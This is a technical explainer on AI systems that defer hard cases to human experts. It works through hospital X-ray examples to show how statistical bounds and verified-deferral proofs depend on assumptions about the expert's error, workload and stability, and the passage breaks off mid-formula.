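# Assumptions about human experts in guarantees for AI systems that defer to people

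## How deferral works and what its guarantees are taken to promise

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human expert, whose answer becomes the system's decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of online shopping, where models process thousands of purchases a day and fraud analysts review only a small fraction, say the hardest 5%. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) reports that Facebook and other platforms have moderated content in a similar way, with an algorithm filtering out plainly inappropriate posts and human moderators screening the rest.

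Researchers often present deferral as a safety measure. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) argues that systems in fields such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, where a single mistake may be unacceptable, must be reliable on each case and not just accurate on average. Montreuil sees teaching the system when to hand a case to a person as the natural remedy. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) also say deferral makes AI systems safer, because difficult or critical decisions go to a human expert.

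Some deferral systems also have mathematical guarantees. These seldom cover the final decision, though they are easily misread that way. In medical diagnosis, for example, a person comes between the machine's output and the patient's diagnosis, so the guarantee applies to the diagnosis only if certain assumptions about that person hold.

### The path of a case

The classifier is a model that maps the features x of a case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, to an answer. The router, which many papers call the rejector, takes the same features and outputs r(x), which is either 0 or 1. If r(x) = 0, the classifier's answer is the final decision, and if r(x) = 1, the case goes to the expert, whose answer is final.

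Most classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer, and the simplest router defers every case whose confidence falls below a set threshold. This threshold router accounts for the model's weaknesses but not the human expert's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanoma when the tumour has no pigment. A threshold router would send those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse than the model at spotting unpigmented tumours, the patient is better off with the model's answer despite its low confidence.

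Learning to defer therefore trains the classifier and the router together, on past cases for which the developers have both the correct answer and the expert's answer. For each new case, the router can then compare the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the best possible router defers whenever the expert's chance is at least as high. This can happen even when the classifier is excellent, because a doctor, for example, can order further tests or read notes that the classifier never received.

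### Abstaining and deferring

Deferring is easy to confuse with abstaining, an older idea in which a machine declines to answer and the analysis does not cover what happens next. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe abstaining as essentially a trade-off in which the classifier answers fewer cases but more accurately.

In that theory, nobody decides the refused cases. Some versions add a fixed penalty for each refusal, which Madras and colleagues showed is equivalent to deferring to a decision-maker whose loss is the same on every case, for example one who is never wrong. Few experts have the same loss on every case. A hospital also can't leave an X-ray unread. Under deferral, a named person, such as the radiologist on duty, decides the case, and that person's mistakes count as the system's mistakes.

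### Coverage, expert error and system risk

Coverage, written c, is the share of cases that the machine decides itself. The remainder, 1 − c, is the deferral rate. Expert error, e(x), is the probability that the expert answers a case with features x wrongly, and m(x) can stand for the same probability for the classifier. System risk, R, is the average error of the two together. It counts the machine's errors on the cases the machine decides and the expert's errors on the rest:

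R = average over all cases of [ (1 − r(x)) · m(x) + r(x) · e(x) ]

Since r(x) is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms survives for any given case. Sorting the cases by who decides them gives a version that is easier to use:

R = c × (machine's error on the cases it decides) + (1 − c) × (expert's error on the deferred cases)

A hypothetical hospital reads 1,000 X-rays a day. The machine keeps 700 easy ones and misreads 4% of them. It defers the other 300, which are hard, to an expert. The machine would have misread 14% of these hard X-rays, while the expert misreads 10%, according to the hospital's earlier measurements.

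| X-rays per day | Who decides | Error | Expected misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | Machine | 4% | 28 |
| 300 hard | Expert | 10% | 30 |
| 1,000 in all | Machine and expert | 5.8% | 58 |

Coverage is 0.7 and system risk is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.058, or 5.8%. If the machine had read every X-ray, it would have misread 28 + 42 = 70 of them, or 7%, so deferral reduces wrong readings by 12 a day. Under a theory of abstaining, we would have reported only the 4% error rate at 70% coverage.

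The expert now makes more than half of the remaining mistakes. Each percentage point of expert error on the hard X-rays adds three misreadings a day. System risk would fall to 2.8% if the expert never erred. At an expert error rate of 14% on the hard X-rays, the hospital would gain nothing by deferring them, and above that rate it would make fewer mistakes if the machine read every X-ray.

How much deferral a system needs also depends on more than the machine's own accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent checks a patient's record against a medical standard. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% for agent and human together, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. A plausible reason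 is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its wrong answers from its right ones, so people spent fewer reviews on answers that were already right.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A statistical guarantee is a bound on system risk averaged over a population of cases. The hospital might want to promise that over the long run no more than 6% of its X-rays get a wrong reading. Techniques for such promises grew partly out of work on abstaining. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv) describes a classifier that rejects as many cases as it must to stay, with high probability, within an error level the user chooses. The bound covers only the accepted cases, which in the hospital are the 700 easy ones. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that follows a stream of AI decisions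 and sends some to an auditor who can correct them. It holds the share of machine errors that escape the auditor to a limit the user sets. As long as machine errors are not too rare, the limit holds in the long run for any sequence of decisions and errors, even one chosen by an adversary. But the method assumes that the auditor corrects every error in the decisions they review. If the hospital's expert were that reliable, the hospital would make 28 mistakes a day, but with the expert's own mistakes included it makes 58.

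Verified deferral is a mathematical proof that the router defers on every input in a stated set, not just on average. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, give the general form of such a claim, which is that for every input with property P, the network's output has property Q. Q can be a condition on the network's confidence, including the condition under which a threshold router defers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, produced proofs very close to this. They trained image classifiers to have low confidence on unfamiliar pictures and on all slightly altered copies of them, partly because low confidence can be used to call in a human. They tested one classifier, trained on ten categories such as dogs and ships, on a photograph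 of a chimpanzee, and proved that its confidence in any category stayed below 22.7% for every image within a small distance of that photograph. A router that defers when confidence is below 50% would send all of those images to a person. In the hospital, the stated set might be every X-ray that differs from a certain blurred scan by no more than a fixed amount per pixel. The proof would show only that these X-rays reach the expert's queue, and it would not involve e(x).

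Neither guarantee provides the case-by-case reliability that Montreuil asks for. A statistical bound can concern whether decisions are correct, but only on average, so it can hold even when bad readings cluster in one kind of patient. A verified deferral holds for each input in its set, but it establishes only where the case goes, and the answer that comes back may still be wrong.

### From deferral to a good decision

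To get from "the system defers" to "the decision is good", one has to add premises, most of them about the expert. "Good" can mean something quite modest here, namely that the hospital's real error rate is the 5.8% it calculated and therefore lower than the 7% of the machine alone. Even this takes five premises:

1. The router sends the right cases to the expert.
2. The hospital knows the expert's error on those cases.
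3. That error stays the same over time.
4. An expert is free to decide each case in time.
5. The expert judges each case as they would have judged it without the machine.

The guarantees address the first premise and mostly take the other four as given.

Sending the right cases to the expert requires some knowledge of the expert. The 300 X-rays are hard for the machine, and the expert's 10% error rate is an average over all of them. They may include a type of fracture on which the expert errs more often than the machine, and those X-rays should have stayed with the machine. A router can identify them only by estimating e(x) from the expert's past answers. In a verified system, the designers specify which cases to defer, and the proof shows that the router defers on all of them, whether or not deferring is the better choice.

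Many evaluations of deferral avoid having to know the expert's error rate by assuming a perfect reviewer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, criticises this assumption and tests simulated reviewers who make mistakes. With no review, the system was right in 92.7% of cases. Deferral rules designed for a perfect reviewer raised that to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time, but lowered it to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time. The result shows that a small drop in reviewer accuracy can turn a benefit into a harm, but it isn't evidence of how accurate real reviewers are, because the simulated reviewers' mistakes were randomly generated. Some papers do account for reviewers' mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes them in its formula for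 total loss, along with a limit on the share of documents sent to review. The paper is theoretical and leaves the size of those mistakes to a future study with people.

The assumption that expert error stays the same dates from the earliest work on learning to defer, in which Madras and colleagues modelled the decision-maker as a fixed black box. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise most methods for still treating human experts as "static oracles with constant performance". Mou and colleagues give the counterexample of a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more while the X-rays get no harder.

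The formula for system risk does not account for whether anyone is free to read the X-ray. Setting r(x) = 1 adds the same e(x) to the sum whether a radiologist opens the file within ten minutes or the next day. Leitão and colleagues trace this to how learning to defer frames the problem, as finding the best decision-maker for each case separately. If one fraud analyst were better than all their colleagues at everything, the router would send that analyst every deferred purchase. Montreuil is still working on the related problem of experts whose availability changes, such as doctors who are available only at certain hours.

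The machine can also change how well the expert performs. The hospital measured its 10% before the machine arrived. Now the expert no longer sees the easy X-rays, and receiving a case is a hint that the machine had trouble with it. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, dispute the common assumption that human performance does not depend on which cases the router defers. In their experiment, 226 people classified images of galaxies that a router had deferred. Those who received mostly one class of galaxy were less accurate on that class than people who received a more balanced mix. The task needed no special training, so radiologists may react differently, but machines can affect clinicians' judgment too. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examines clinicians' automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output,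 or lack of output, instead of checking the case. Withholding a model's less reliable predictions reduced the harm from this bias overall, but it also led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had.

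## What statistical bounds assume about the expert

Most of the theory of learning to defer assumes that the expert's chance of being wrong on a given kind of case never changes. This assumption is easiest to see in the 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag, which gives the full argument, from the definition of a mistake to a bound on how often a trained system will make one. Much of the later theory builds on its setup.

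### The loss and the best router

Mozannar and Sontag write the average error of the machine and the expert together as

L(h, r) = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{M ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where h is the classifier, r is the router, y is the correct answer and M is the expert's answer. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so a case adds 1 to the total when whoever decided it got it wrong. The average runs over cases and also over the expert's possible answers to each case, because a radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on two occasions. For cases with features x, the first indicator averages out to the classifier's error m(x) and the second to the expert's error e(x), so L is system risk, R, under another name.

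No case affects the loss on any other, so the best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. The classifier should give the most probable answer, and the best router, as mentioned earlier, defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right:

P(expert is right, given x) ≥ P(most probable answer, given x)

On one of the hospital's hard X-rays, the expert is right with probability 0.90 and the classifier with probability 0.86, so the router defers.

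If there is no limit on the choice of classifier, the best classifier is the same for every expert. Real classifiers have limited capacity, so the best one also depends on the expert. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and an expert who is perfect on one of them. A simple classifier fitted to both groups does badly on both, but one fitted without the expert's group can do well on the other. Both the router and the classifier of a system trained this way are therefore adapted to the expert.

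### A bound for a system trained on past cases

The best rule depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Developers have only a sample of n past cases. Theorem 2 in the paper bounds what they lose by learning from the sample. It applies to questions with two possible answers, and to the classifier ĥ and router r̂ that together make the fewest errors on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

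L(ĥ, r̂) ≤ L(h\*, r\*) + Rad(H, n) + Rad(G, n) + Rad(G, nq/2) + 2√(ln(2/δ) / 2n) + (q/2) · exp(−nq/8)

Here H and G are the sets of classifiers and routers available in training, and q is the expert's error rate over all cases, deferred or not. L(h\*, r\*) is the lowest system risk of any pair from those sets. The terms after it account for the limited amount of data.

Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a set of models can fit pure noise. Each of n cases is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the complexity reflects how closely the best model in the set can match those labels. A set that matches coin tosses well can also fit chance patterns in real data. The complexity usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. The bound adds Rad(H, n) for choosing a classifier and Rad(G, n) for choosing a router.

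The router's complexity appears a second time, with a smaller sample, because the expert's part of the loss is nonzero only on cases the expert got wrong. The relevant sample for that part is the set of the expert's mistakes, which has an expected size of nq. The chance that it contains fewer than half that number is at most exp(−nq/8), so nq/2 appears in one term and the exponential in another. The remaining term, with the square root, accounts for ordinary sampling variation and grows if the developers want more certainty.

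Suppose the expert misread 5% of the hospital's 10,000 past X-rays. The bound uses 250 of these 500 mistakes. The exponential term is negligible. For 95% certainty (δ = 0.05), the square-root term is 2.7 percentage points, and with a million X-rays it would be 0.3 points.

The term Rad(G, nq/2) in the bound grows as the expert makes fewer mistakes, although a nearly perfect expert ought to be easy to defer to. This comes from a shortcut in the proof, which drops a factor equal to the share of cases the expert got wrong. For an expert who never errs, Mozannar and Sontag recover an earlier bound for abstaining without penalty.

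### Where the expert enters

The theorem holds for any expert, good or bad, as long as the expert stays the same throughout. Mozannar and Sontag assume that the n cases are drawn independently from one population, and that each recorded answer is drawn from the distribution of M given that case's features and correct answer. The loss L averages over the same distribution.

The bounds have no time index, so they assume that a radiologist is as likely to misread an X-ray in the tenth hour of a shift as an identical one in the first. They also assume that earlier cases have no effect, so a faint fracture is as easy to spot after fifty healthy scans as after five broken wrists. Finally, they assume that the expert's prediction, M, does not depend on the router or the classifier, so the expert has to behave in use as they did when labelling the training data.

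Workload is missing too. The paper allows an extra penalty for each deferral, but this doesn't cap the expert's workload, because the penalty per case stays the same however many cases the router sends. Suppose the hospital sets the penalty at 2 percentage points of error. Deferring a hard X-ray then counts as 10% + 2% = 12%, which is still less than the 14% for keeping it. The router will defer all 300 hard X-rays on an ordinary day, and all 900 on a day with three times as many. In an experiment on chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag also fixed the share of cases the machine kept, by ranking the whole test set and deferring the top of the ranking. That limits the share of cases deferred, but not how many reach the expert in an hour. Work on congested experts, such as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), addresses this problem.

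The experiments in the 2020 paper use simulated experts, who satisfy the assumption by construction. In one, the expert imitated an average person by drawing at random from the answers that fifty online workers had given for each photograph. This expert was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 93.2% of the time on the photographs that the best-performing router deferred. The whole system was right 96.3% of the time, whereas the formula for system risk would have predicted 97.3% from the expert's overall accuracy. So even when the expert is perfectly stable, system risk depends on their error on the deferred cases rather than their overall error.

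### Consistency guarantees

Theorem 2 applies to the pair of models with the fewest errors on the sample, and finding that pair is computationally hard. Developers instead train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss, that standard methods can minimise. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises system risk.

The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag propose requires a network with one output for each possible answer and one more for deferring. The outputs are positive and add up to 1. For each training case, the network pays a penalty of −log(output for the correct answer). If the expert got the case right, it also pays −log(output for deferring). Write a(x) for the expert's chance of being right, which is 1 − e(x). At the minimum, the outputs are

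- P(answer, given x) / (1 + a(x)) for each answer
- a(x) / (1 + a(x)) for deferring

The outputs all have the same denominator, so choosing the largest one gives the best rule. For the hard X-ray, the classifier's best answer gets 0.86/1.90 = 0.45 and deferring gets 0.90/1.90 = 0.47.

Consistency can make a practical difference. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to sort photographs into ten categories, with a simulated expert who knew five categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. Training with their surrogate loss gave 93.4% accuracy. Training with a version of the earlier loss by Madras and colleagues, which is not consistent, produced a router that almost never deferred, and accuracy stayed at 90.4%.

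But consistency describes what happens in the limit, and with no restriction on the models. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, also consider two properties that apply to a restricted set of models H, such as neural networks of a certain size. One is realizable H-consistency. If some model in H could reach zero system risk with the expert's help, then minimising the surrogate over H must find a model that does. The other is an H-consistency bound, which holds for every model in H, including one whose training stopped early. Leaving aside a correction on each side for the restriction to H, it has the form

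excess system risk ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss)

where "excess" means the amount above the minimum, and Γ is a function that never decreases and is zero at zero. Mao and colleagues (2024) found losses with both properties, and ordinary consistency as well, for a single expert. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, proves H-consistency bounds for systems with several experts, and Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, add realizable H-consistency for several experts.

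A 2026 result shows what such a bound looks like with numbers in it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, train the classifier and the estimate of each expert's accuracy separately, so that they don't compete for the same total of 1. They prove that

excess system risk ≤ C · √(excess surrogate loss)

where C is 2√2, or about 2.8, if each expert has enough weight in the surrogate. Earlier constants grew with the number of experts. If training ends with the surrogate 0.0001 above its minimum, system risk is at most 2.8 percentage points above its own.

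These advances all concern the step from surrogate risk to system risk, and they keep the same kind of expert. Mao and colleagues (2024) define an expert as "a fixed predictor". Mao and colleagues (2025) say that an expert may be a person or a trained model, and represent both as a function of the case. Taken literally, this assumption is stricter than the 2020 paper's, because a function always gives the same answer to the same X-ray. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that overuse one or two experts and neglect the specialists. It mentions human specialists as possible experts, but its theorems assume that every expert is a fixed, pre-trained model. Treating an expert as fixed is accurate for a model whose weights nobody changes, but it is an idealisation when the expert is a radiologist.

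Montreuil and colleagues acknowledge this, listing experts who change over time, limits on experts' availability and the calibration of human trust as future work. Some research on sequential decisions, including *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), has started to relax the assumption with rules that change over time.

### Bounds that leave the expert out

Selective classification, the modern form of abstaining, needs no assumption about the expert, because its bound covers only the cases the machine keeps. Geifman and El-Yaniv define selective risk as

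selective risk = average of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{machine keeps x} ] / coverage

Dividing the machine's errors by coverage gives its error rate on the cases it keeps, which excludes the rejected cases entirely.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method takes a trained classifier and a set of labelled cases, ranked by the classifier's confidence, and searches for the confidence threshold that keeps as many cases as possible within a chosen error limit. At each threshold, it counts the errors among the kept cases and calculates the highest true error rate compatible with that count. On photographs from ten categories, they asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% certainty. The classifier kept 78.6% of new photographs and got 0.92% of them wrong.

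The bound does not cover the other 21.4% of cases. If a person took them over and erred on 10% of them, system risk would be 0.786 × 0.92% + 0.214 × 10% = 2.9%, about three times the level that the user asked for. If the person got every one wrong, it would be about 22%. The guarantee on the kept cases would hold either way. Geifman and El-Yaniv mention the issue of human error only in passing, when they imagine a self-driving car that hands control to a driver who is "hopefully not sleeping". To turn a bound on selective risk into a bound on system risk, someone has to supply the expert's error rate on the rejected cases.

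### When the expert's error changes

Suppose the expert's error was e(x) when the developers collected their data and is e′(x) in use, while the classifier, the router and the mix of cases stay the same. The machine's part of system risk is then identical before and after. Subtracting the old risk from the new one leaves

R′ − R = average of [ r(x) · (e′(x) − e(x)) ]

Kept cases add nothing to the change in risk, because r(x) = 0 for them. The change is therefore at most the deferral rate times the largest change in the expert's error on any kind of deferred case.

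The hospital's router defers 30% of X-rays to the expert. If the expert's error on them rises from 10% to 20%, system risk rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points, from 5.8% to 8.8%, and the hospital misreads 88 X-rays a day instead of 58. It would misread only 70 (7.0%) if the machine kept every X-ray, so deferral is now harmful, although neither the classifier nor the router has changed. If the hospital has promised a risk of at most 6%, which is 0.2 points above the calculated 5.8%, an increase in expert error from 10% to just under 10.7% is enough to reach that limit.

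Some of the extra risk is unavoidable, because the expert really is worse. The avoidable part is the router's regret, meaning the difference between its risk and that of the best router for the new expert, with the same classifier. Suppose the old router was the best one for the old expert. Where the two routers agree, they produce the same risk. They can disagree in two ways:

- The old router defers and the new one keeps the case. Then e(x) ≤ m(x) < e′(x), because deferring used to be at least as good and is now worse. Deferring wastes e′(x) − m(x), which is no more than e′(x) − e(x).
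- The old router keeps the case and the new one defers. Then e′(x) ≤ m(x) < e(x), because the expert has become at least as good as the machine. Keeping the case wastes m(x) − e′(x), which is less than e(x) − e′(x).

Either way, the waste on a case is at most the change in the expert's error on it. So regret is at most the average of |e′(x) − e(x)| over all cases, counting those where the two routers agree as zero.

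In the hospital, the new router would keep all 300 hard X-rays, so the bound on regret is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The actual regret is smaller, 8.8% − 7.0% = 1.8 points, because the expert started out 4 points better than the machine on these X-rays, and deferring became the worse choice only after the expert's error had risen by more than that. If the expert's error had risen only to 13%, system risk would have reached 6.7%, above the promised 6%, but regret would have been zero because deferring would still have been the best choice.

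The opposite can also happen. Suppose half of the 300 hard X-rays show wrists and half show ankles, and the machine misreads 14% of each. The expert's error rises from 10% to 20% on wrists and falls from 10% to zero on ankles. The hospital still misreads 58 X-rays a day, so its overall error rate stays the same. But the best router would now have the machine read the wrists, which would avoid 9 of those misreadings.

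More training data from before the expert changed does not solve the problem. A trained router is seldom exactly the best one for the old expert, so its regret also includes the amount by which it originally fell short. Theorem 2 bounds that part, and it shrinks as n grows. The part caused by the change in the expert does not depend on n. With a million old X-rays instead of 10,000, the hospital would know the expert's former error very precisely, but system risk would still be 3 points higher than expected.

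Extra data can help indirectly by improving the classifier, so that the system relies less on the expert. In the experiment with ten categories of photographs and an expert who knew five, Mozannar and Sontag's system classified 25.7% of cases itself after training on 1,000 photographs and 71.4% after training on 50,000. If the expert's error on deferred photographs then rose by 10 percentage points, risk would rise by 7.4 points for the system trained on 1,000 photographs and by 2.9 points for the one trained on 50,000.

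Mozannar and Sontag state their assumption about where the expert's answers come from, so none of this is a mistake in the theorem. Under that assumption, their result is very general and holds even for experts who are careless, biased or inconsistent, or who use information that the machine never sees. It also allows some variation over time. If a radiologist errs on 5% of X-rays in the morning and 15% in the afternoon, and the training data contain mornings and afternoons in the same proportions as later use, then M is the mixture of the two and gives the correct average error rate. The answers must still be independent. A thousand labels from two bad afternoons contain less information than a thousand spread over a year, but they count the same in the formula.

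This defence is right about the theorem, but the hospital still has to show that e′ is close to e on the deferred cases, which the theorem can't do. The sensitivity formula gives how close they must be.

### Why calibration is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that calibration alone does not make it safe to combine a machine's predictions with a person's. An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, 90% of the X-rays to which it gives a 90% chance of a fracture do show one. Assuming that the machine and the person are both calibrated is therefore not enough to replace recorded answers from the expert.

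One theorem covers questions with two possible answers and any fixed rule that turns the agents' probabilities into a decision. A rule is reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. This is a low bar, since people normally want a combination to beat the best agent. Under the theorem, every reliable rule follows a single agent and can depart from it only when another agent is completely certain (apart from a technicality for probabilities of exactly 50%). A threshold router follows the machine on some cases and the person on others, so it isn't reliable in this sense.

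The proof constructs situations in which a given rule fails. The same construction gives a small example with 64 X-rays, in which the machine decides when its confidence is at least 70% and the radiologist decides otherwise.

| X-rays | Fracture? | Machine's probability of a fracture | Radiologist's probability of a fracture | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | Machine | Right |
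| 27 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.9 | Machine | Right |
| 2 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.4 | Machine | Right |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 1.0 | Radiologist | Right |
| 3 | No | 0.9 | 0.4 | Machine | Wrong |
| 3 | No | 0.4 | 0.9 | Radiologist | Wrong |

Both agents are calibrated. The machine assigns a fracture probability of 0.9 to 30 X-rays, of which 27 show a fracture, and 0.4 to 5 X-rays, of which 2 do. The same is true of the radiologist. Each would make 5 mistakes working alone, but together they make 6. The machine's 0.9 is correct on average but badly wrong for the X-rays to which the radiologist gives 0.4. Peng and colleagues trace the theorem to this effect, in which a calibrated probability stops being calibrated once the other agent's probability is also known. The only exception is certainty, because a calibrated agent who is certain is always right. They suggest that one agent could make all the decisions while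 the other overrides only obvious errors, much as automated systems make line calls in tennis.

The theorem shows that a rule will fail in some situation, but not that such situations are common. It concerns the number of wrong answers. If the aim is instead to keep the squared error of the agents' probabilities low, averaging them is reliable. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to questions with more than two answers.

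Combining two decision-makers can also worsen things that average accuracy doesn't measure. Mozannar and Sontag tested a system for detecting hateful or offensive tweets, and compared how often it wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English with how often it wrongly flagged other tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated expert alone, and 0.45 when a router chose between them by comparing their estimated confidence.

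Learning to defer avoids the problem in the table because it uses records of the machine, the expert and the correct answers together. Peng and colleagues argue that a guarantee requires such records unless the agents' judgements are independent. In the example, the records would show that the radiologist is right about all 30 X-rays to which the machine gives 0.9, but only about 2 of the 5 to which it gives 0.4. The best router therefore defers the 30 and keeps the 5, the reverse of what the threshold router does, and the total falls to 2 mistakes. That result depends on the radiologist continuing to read those 30 X-rays as accurately as in the records. If the radiologist began to misread 20% of them, the system would make 8 mistakes, compared with 5 for the machine alone.

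## What a verified deferral proves

A statistical bound depends on records of the expert's past answers. A verified deferral needs no such records, because it is a claim about the router alone. Suppose the router gives each case a deferral score s(x) and defers when the score is above a threshold t. For a stated set S of inputs, the claim is

s(x) > t for every x in S

S is often the set of all images that differ from one image x₀, such as the hospital's blurred scan, by at most ε in each pixel. These small changes matter because they can drastically change a neural network's output. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph in which changing a single pixel made a network classify a red traffic light as green.

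Testing cannot establish the claim for all of S. An image of 100 pixels, each with three permitted values, has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ versions. As Afzal and colleagues point out, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. A verifier instead analyzes all of S at once. It returns a proof, a counterexample (here, an image in S that the router would keep) or no conclusion. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it also always reaches a correct conclusion. Incomplete verifiers sometimes fail to prove true claims, but they can handle larger networks.

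### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest sound but incomplete methods. It follows the lowest and highest possible value of each number in the network, one layer at a time. A network small enough to check by hand has one input, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ReLU(2x − 0.5)

s = 1 − h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The router defers if s is above zero, and S contains every x from 0.4 to 0.6.

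1. Doubling x gives a number between 0.8 and 1.2, and subtracting 0.5 gives one between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. Both ends are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and h lies in [0.3, 0.7].
3. A larger h means a smaller s, so the lowest score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the highest is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

The score is never below 0.3, so the router defers on every input in S. A few sums have covered infinitely many inputs.

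A real layer has a matrix of weights W and a vector of constants b. The rule for it is the same:

highest output = ReLU(W⁺ · highest input + W⁻ · lowest input + b)

lowest output = ReLU(W⁺ · lowest input + W⁻ · highest input + b)

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The negative weights swap the ends of the interval, as in step 3.

If S ran from 0.4 to 0.8, the method would give a score between −0.1 and 0.7 and prove nothing. This failure reflects the router's actual behavior, because at x = 0.8 the score is −0.1 and the router keeps the case. Other failures come from the method itself. Take a network with two identical hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both equal to ReLU(2x − 0.5), and the score s = 0.3 + h₁ − h₂. The units cancel, so the score is always 0.3. But the method bounds each unit separately, so for x between 0.4 and 0.6 it combines the lowest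 h₁ with the highest h₂ and gets a lower bound of 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1.

Splitting S in two solves the problem here. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, both units lie in [0.3, 0.5] and the lowest score is 0.1. For x between 0.5 and 0.6, they lie in [0.5, 0.7] and the lowest score is also 0.1. Together, these two results prove the claim for all of S. Splitting requires much more computation when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of 100 pixels produces 2¹⁰⁰ pieces.

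The slack also builds up from layer to layer, as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) found that the bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks but become tight if developers train the network to keep them tight. However, *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for a certain dataset of three points on a line, interval analysis cannot prove any ReLU network completely robust, even though completely robust networks exist. Training with interval bounds can also reduce accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) reports that in one test, a network trained this way misclassified 50.5% of ordinary photographs from ten categories.

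### The nearest published results

No published work appears to verify deferral to a human end to end, from the features of a case to the final decision. Network verification and deferral to humans have mostly developed as separate subjects. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, covers them in separate sections. Verifying the router is a fairly ordinary problem, since a deferral score is another output of a network. The closest results concern confidence, which is all that a threshold router uses.

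The certified bound for the chimpanzee photograph described earlier is one of these. Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bounds on a network's raw scores for its possible answers to limit how large a lead any answer's score could have over any other's. They then converted those limits into a bound on confidence. For the hospital's X-rays, with two possible answers, a lead of at most 0.4 means a confidence of at most 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. To keep the bounds low, they also trained their ten-category classifier on a pool of 50 million other images.

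A year later, the same three researchers judged that this approach cost too much accuracy. It needed fairly shallow networks, and the ten-category classifier reached only 91%. In its place, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, used a separate network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image is of a familiar kind. If the discriminator's estimate is at most p everywhere in S, and there are K possible answers, then

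confidence ≤ p + (1 − p)/K

With ten answers and p = 0.1, confidence stays at or below 19%. The verifier has to examine only the discriminator, so the classifier can be of any size and complexity. The same approach would suit a deferral system with a small router and a large classifier.

Afzal and colleagues built something more general, a language for writing conditions on confidence and combining them with "and" and "or". Most verifiers can't handle confidence directly, because the formula for it contains exponentials. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace "confidence is below b%" with a simpler condition, that the leading raw score is less than δ ahead of the runner-up, where

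δ = −ln(100/b − 1)

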